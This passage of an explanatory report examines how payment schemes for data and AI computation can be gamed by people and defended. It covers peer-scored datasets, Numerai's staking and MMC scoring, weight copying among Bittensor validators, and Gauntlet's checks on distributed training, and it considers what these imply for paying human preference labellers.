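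Payments also have to stay above zero and within the budget, so the buyer rescales the scores, which considerably weakens the incentive. If 99% is the strongest conclusion a vendor's data can support and the maximum payment is $10,000, the honest vendor in the example expects about $7,830, while someone who invents data that favour neither chatbot gets about $7,260. Chen, Shen and Zheng acknowledge that people without any real data can make money this way, and more if they open several accounts.

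The guarantees rest on three assumptions that vendors could break:

- **The datasets are related only through θ.** As with peer scores for single labels, this fails if two vendors' workers copy the same chatbot.
- **Everyone accepts the same model of how the data arise.** The buyer uses this model to work out what a dataset implies, so a vendor that collected its data differently could get the wrong score even if it is honest.
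- **The buyer can verify identities.** Each vendor must submit only one dataset and receive only one payment.

A buyer who purchases data repeatedly can use a second version, which compares each dataset with the other contributors' data from the same day and the next day. This version resembles the subtraction rule for labels and keeps payments within limits for any kind of data, but it still pays people for invented data.

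Chen, Qi and colleagues return to using a test set, but instead of measuring test accuracy, they score a dataset by its mutual information with the test data, based on what the two imply about the model's true parameters. A vendor that drops or repeats items just to make its data resemble the test data adds no information about those parameters, so it can't raise its expected score that way. Adding text from a chatbot trained only on the vendor's own data can't raise it either, but text from a chatbot that learned from other sources can, because it may add information.

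Mutual information between whole datasets is hard to estimate, but on pairs of image datasets where the researchers had set the true amount, their method's estimates had a rank correlation of about 0.97 with the true values, compared with 0.28 to 0.77 for earlier methods. In experiments that also included preference data, the score fell when changes made a dataset more like the test data but less informative, while test accuracy could rise.

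This protection fails if a vendor obtains the test items and copies them into its data, because the vendor's data and the test set then share information unrelated to the model's parameters. The proof also concerns a method of preparing data, averaged over many pairs of datasets, but a buyer usually has only one finished dataset from each vendor. For that case, Chen, Qi and colleagues suggest scoring random samples of the dataset, which they describe as a heuristic.

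## Systems that already pay by measured contribution

The hedge fund Numerai has bought stock market predictions from outside data scientists since about 2016. It gives them data for building forecasting models, combines their predictions into its Meta Model, and trades on the result. A data scientist's weight in the Meta Model depends on how much of Numerai's cryptocurrency, Numeraire (NMR), they stake. Staking means locking up the tokens and losing some or all of them if the predictions do badly. Numerai paid out $254,137 for December 2025.

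### Why forecasters have to stake money

Numerai at first paid forecasters for how well their models performed on historical data. When it announced its token, it explained that they could "only win bitcoin", so they had nothing to lose. *Numeraire*, the project's founding paper (Craib, Bradway and colleagues, 2017), describes how this encouraged deliberate overfitting. A forecaster could try many versions of a model on the same historical data and submit the one that scored highest, even if it had only fit chance patterns and would fail on new data.

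Multiple accounts were also a problem, though the founding paper doesn't discuss them. In *How was the tournament at the beginning of numerai?*, a participant who joined in August 2016 recalls that some people uploaded thousands of random predictions. The rules allowed one account each, but people "abused this heavily", and finding the connected accounts took a lot of time. If entries can't lose money, submitting more random ones raises the chance of a payout at no financial risk.

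Craib and colleagues proposed an auction for a fixed prize pool. Each forecaster names a stake *s* and a confidence *c*, which is the number of NMR they would risk to win $1. If their predictions beat a coin flip on new data, they get their stake back and win *s*/*c* dollars. If not, Numerai destroys the stake. Numerai starts with the highest *c* and works down until the pool runs out. If a dollar buys *e* NMR and the model has probability *p* of succeeding, the forecaster at least breaks even on average when

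$$p \ge \frac{c}{c+e}$$

A bid shows only the least confidence a forecaster could have, although Craib and colleagues conclude that it reveals their actual confidence. If one NMR costs $1, a forecaster who risks 4 NMR to win each dollar must be at least 80% sure of success to avoid losing money on average. A forecaster who is exactly 80% sure breaks even on average by bidding 4, but makes $0.20 per NMR staked by bidding 2. Forecasters should therefore bid as low as they can without missing out on the pool.

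A year later, Numerai reported a backtest in which staked models returned 20.9% and unstaked models 16.6% at the same volatility. This suggests staking helped separate good models from bad ones, although the founding paper cautions against trusting evidence such as an operator's own backtest.

### Three accounts and a bonus

Stakes didn't stop people from using several accounts to game the rules. Numerai's *Leaderboard Bonus Exploit Uncovered* describes three accounts that each staked 40 NMR on the same day in October 2019. Their scores added up to zero in every round, so gains on one account roughly cancelled losses on the others. But Numerai also paid a bonus to highly ranked accounts, and because the three accounts used very different models, one of them was likely to rank highly. The 120 NMR grew to 222 in less than six months, a return of 85%.

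Numerai decided to reverse the payouts and ban the accounts, then changed its mind. The accounts kept their earnings and lost only the bonus for its remaining 100 days. Numerai reasoned that whoever ran the accounts had taken some real risk by never rebalancing the stakes, and that Numerai itself was responsible for designing payouts nobody could exploit. A participant's blog post, *Numerai tournament changes over MMC ranking and leaderboard bonus elimination* (2020), gives September as the planned end of the bonus.

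Without a bonus, equal stakes on exactly opposite predictions earn nothing, so removing the bonus was a sound way to stop this scheme. But the latest rules, set out in Numerai's *Staking*, make gains and losses unequal again. In rounds from November 6, 2026, a stake can earn up to 200% but can't lose more than 100%. If one model earns 150%, its exact opposite loses only 100%, and the pair makes a profit. Gains and losses of up to 100% still cancel out. The rules make this scheme possible, but it isn't a reported exploit, and scores may rarely be high enough for it to matter.

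### Paying for what the fund doesn't already know

Numerai's simplest score, CORR, is the correlation between a forecaster's predictions and a target based on later stock returns. Numerai already has models with good correlations, so paying for CORR can mean paying for predictions it could make itself. Meta Model Contribution (MMC) is meant to avoid this.

The first version of MMC was a leave-one-out value. Numerai's *MMC(2)* replaced it with a score for whatever remains of a forecaster's predictions after subtracting the part the Meta Model explains. If everything is on a standard scale, this is

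$$\text{MMC} = r_{py} - r_{pm}\,r_{my}$$

where *r* is a correlation, *p* stands for the forecaster's predictions, *m* for the Meta Model and *y* for the outcome. Suppose the Meta Model's correlation with the outcome is 0.025. Someone who copies it exactly scores 0.025 − 1 × 0.025 = 0. Someone whose own correlation is 0.03, and whose predictions correlate with the Meta Model at 0.8, scores 0.03 − 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.01. Conditioning peer scores on a chatbot's labels works in a similar way, except that Numerai compares the remainder with what happened in the market and not with a colleague's answer.

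Pay is also proportional to the stake, so splitting a stake between two accounts with the same predictions earns nothing extra.

Numerai also tried a more direct measure, True Contribution (TC), which estimated how much a forecaster's predictions improved the returns of Numerai's final portfolio. According to Numerai's *Changing Scoring & Payouts Again To MMC Only*, from late 2023, TC was a "blackbox" that depended on the portfolio software's settings and the size of the funds. Being paid by TC was also optional, and many large stakers with persistently negative TC chose to be paid by CORR instead, so they could earn money while hurting the fund. The average return on stakes was 30.65% over a year in which the fund did poorly.

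Numerai announced that it would pay only for MMC, and said it hoped fewer people would stake. In replies to *Changing Scoring & Payouts Again To MMC Only*, participants objected that everyone would keep changing their models to chase whatever the Meta Model had missed. The rule that Numerai adopted in January 2024 was milder and kept some weight on CORR. It has changed three times since:

| Rounds from | Score that determines pay | Other changes |
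|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 0.5 × CORR + 2 × MMC | TC dropped |
| January 2026 | 0.75 × CORR + 2.25 × MMC | New target |
| August 28, 2026 | 3 × CORR + 15 × MMC | Scored over 60 trading days instead of 20 |
| November 6, 2026 | 8 × NCORR + 32 × NMMC | Scores exclude common risks; higher cap on gains |

The multipliers before and after August 2026 aren't comparable, because forecasters now spread their stake over 64 rounds. Numerai's *New Target for Payouts and Data V5.2* says the January 2026 target was meant to encourage models that are "maximally valuable to our business". Numerai's *Scoring* defines NCORR and NMMC as versions of the two scores that first remove the effect of a set of common risk factors.

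Numerai also planned a penalty, from November 14, for predictions that change too quickly to trade on. It measures the change, or churn, as a number *x* and multiplies any positive payout by

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{2}{1+e^{10(x-0.1)}}\right)$$

A forecaster with a churn of 0.2 keeps 54% of the payout, and one with a churn of 0.5 keeps under 4%. Numerai (2026) had already introduced the same penalty in Signals, its second tournament, because predictions with a churn of 0.5 are effectively impossible to trade.

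It is too early to tell whether the November rules work, since a round takes about 12 weeks to score. The 2024 rule ended the option of being paid for CORR alone, but bad forecasters still lose influence slowly. One participant in the 2023 discussion found that 33 of the 50 largest stakes had below-average results and together controlled 48.7% of the Meta Model. A large stake can reflect a forecaster's confidence or just their wealth.

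### Copying scores on Bittensor

Bittensor is a network that pays for AI work in its own cryptocurrency, TAO. It had 128 active subnets in March 2026, each a market for one kind of task, according to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026). "Miners" do the work and "validators" score it. Miners receive 41% of a subnet's new tokens, validators another 41%, and the subnet's owner 18%.

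Validators' scores count in proportion to their stakes. For each miner, the protocol finds the highest score that validators with at least half the stake met or exceeded, and cuts any higher score down to that level. Suppose validators with 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake give a miner 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. The limit is 0.5, so the first validator's 0.9 counts as 0.5 and the miner's total is 0.475. Miners are paid in proportion to their totals. Validators earn more if they have a larger stake and score close to the consensus.

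The validators' part of this is close to output agreement, except that scores used to be public straight away. A validator could wait for them, calculate the consensus and submit that. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* explains that these copiers matched the consensus better than any honest validator could, and earned more per token staked without evaluating anything.

Bittensor's countermeasure is called commit-reveal. Validators submit encrypted scores, which become readable only after a delay, so a copier has to use old ones. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from the network's developer Opentensor, simulated this with real data from 30 subnets and an artificial copier who held 5% of the stake:

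- On 20 subnets, some delay between 1.2 and 22.8 hours was enough to push the copier's return below the median validator's.
- On the other 10, no delay of up to about a day did so.
- On none did the return fall below 82% of the median. A copier who gave up and staked with an honest validator instead would pay an 18% fee, so copying still beat quitting everywhere.

Delay also slows the discovery of good new miners, and it works only if miners' performance changes quickly enough to make old scores wrong. According to Bittensor's guide, "nothing can prevent weight copying" where rankings hardly change.

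The third version of commit-reveal launched in December 2024, according to Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0*. TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying* quotes a staking company's claim that the difference in returns between copiers and other validators is now "negligible". The company has an interest in saying so, and even if it is right, copiers are still better off at equal returns because honest validators pay for the evaluation.

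### Who gets the rewards

The broadest outside measurement comes from Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, who analysed 121,567 wallets on 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025. Both work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI company. In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake and received about 24% of the rewards. They also compared how closely rewards followed stake and performance, where 1 is a perfect correlation:

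| | Stake and reward | Performance and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Validators | 0.80–0.95 | About 0.50 |
| Miners | 0.50–0.80 | 0.10–0.30 |

Lui and Sun conclude that the network rewards money much more than quality. For validators this is partly by design, since the formula pays them in proportion to their stake. The result for miners is more surprising because their stake isn't in the formula. Successful miners may have kept the tokens they earned, in which case their rewards produced their stakes. The performance measure also reflects agreement among validators, so it would miss good work that validators failed to recognise.

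The concentration of stake is worrying whatever its cause. In over half the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority of the stake, enough to set the consensus together. Lui and Sun propose capping how much stake counts per wallet, which in their simulation raised the share of wallets needed for a majority to about 20%. But a large holder could get around the cap by splitting its stake across more wallets. In February 2025, Bittensor changed how it values subnets, so these figures may no longer describe the network.

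### Paying for a measured fall in loss

One Bittensor subnet pays for measured improvement of a model. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) describe its payment system, Gauntlet, in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. They used it to train a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. Anyone could join, train on their own computers and submit updates to the shared model. Each round, a validator tested some of the updates by measuring how much each one lowered the model's loss on randomly chosen text.

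These measurements varied so much from round to round that Gauntlet doesn't base payments directly on them. Instead, it ranks participants against each other within a round and builds up a rating over time, like a chess rating.

Lidin and colleagues describe two ways participants can get paid without doing the computation: copying someone else's update before the deadline, and registering several times with identical updates. To catch both, Gauntlet assigns each participant different training text. An update computed from the assigned text should improve the model more on that text than on other text, while a copied update should show no consistent difference, which pulls the participant's score towards zero.

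Gauntlet also squares scores before dividing the pay, to discourage people from spreading their computers over many accounts. If ten weak accounts each score 1 and one strong account scores 5, the strong account earns 25 shares and the ten earn 10 between them. Pooling the computers of ten equal accounts into one earns more only if the single account scores more than √10 (about 3.2) times as much as each of the ten did.

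The model learned faster than a conventionally trained one during the first half of the run, which suggests that participants did extra work to earn more. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, then used Gauntlet to train a model with 72 billion parameters. It performed about as well as Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 70B, so open participation didn't ruin the training. It is harder to judge how much cheating the checks prevented, because the 2025 paper doesn't report the number of attempts.

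Gauntlet buys computation, not data. Its check for copying depends on the buyer handing out the text, whereas a data vendor brings its own.

### Preference labels have no later outcome

Royalties based on estimated influence, and vendor contracts tied to a model's results, would more closely resemble buying preference data. There is little evidence about how people behave under them. Lee and colleagues' logo experiment can't show what rights holders would do for real money, and Outlier doesn't define its outcome-based rewards.

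Numerai's experience applies only partly to human feedback. Its forecasters are scored against stock returns, which neither they nor the fund controls, so someone who departs from the Meta Model at random will lose about as often as they gain. Preference labels have no comparable outside outcome to be scored against. A buyer who wanted to pay workers for what they add to an existing reward model would have to compare the part of their labels that the model doesn't predict with other people's judgements. If those judgements come from trusted experts, the scheme is an audit and takes as much expert time as one. If they come from other workers, it is peer prediction and allows the same shortcuts.

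Opentensor's working paper makes a similar distinction. It recommends delayed publication for tasks such as weather forecasting, where the correct answer becomes known later. For tasks such as summarising text, it proposes peer prediction, including Shnayder and colleagues' rule, but doesn't test it. A labelling company can easily prevent workers from seeing each other's answers until everyone has finished, but the workers could still all ask the same chatbot.

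The three-account scheme carries over more directly, because it exploited the payment structure and required no forecasting skill. A labelling platform that gives bonuses to its top-ranked workers and never fines the rest is open to the same scheme. One person could run several accounts with different shortcuts, such as always choosing the longer answer on one and the shorter on another, and collect the bonus on whichever happened to rank highest.

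Stakes would discourage this, but they are a poor fit for people who earn $15 an hour and already wait unpaid for tasks. If stakes also determined the weight of each person's labels, as they do at Numerai and on Bittensor, the reward model would mainly reflect the preferences of those who could afford the largest stakes.
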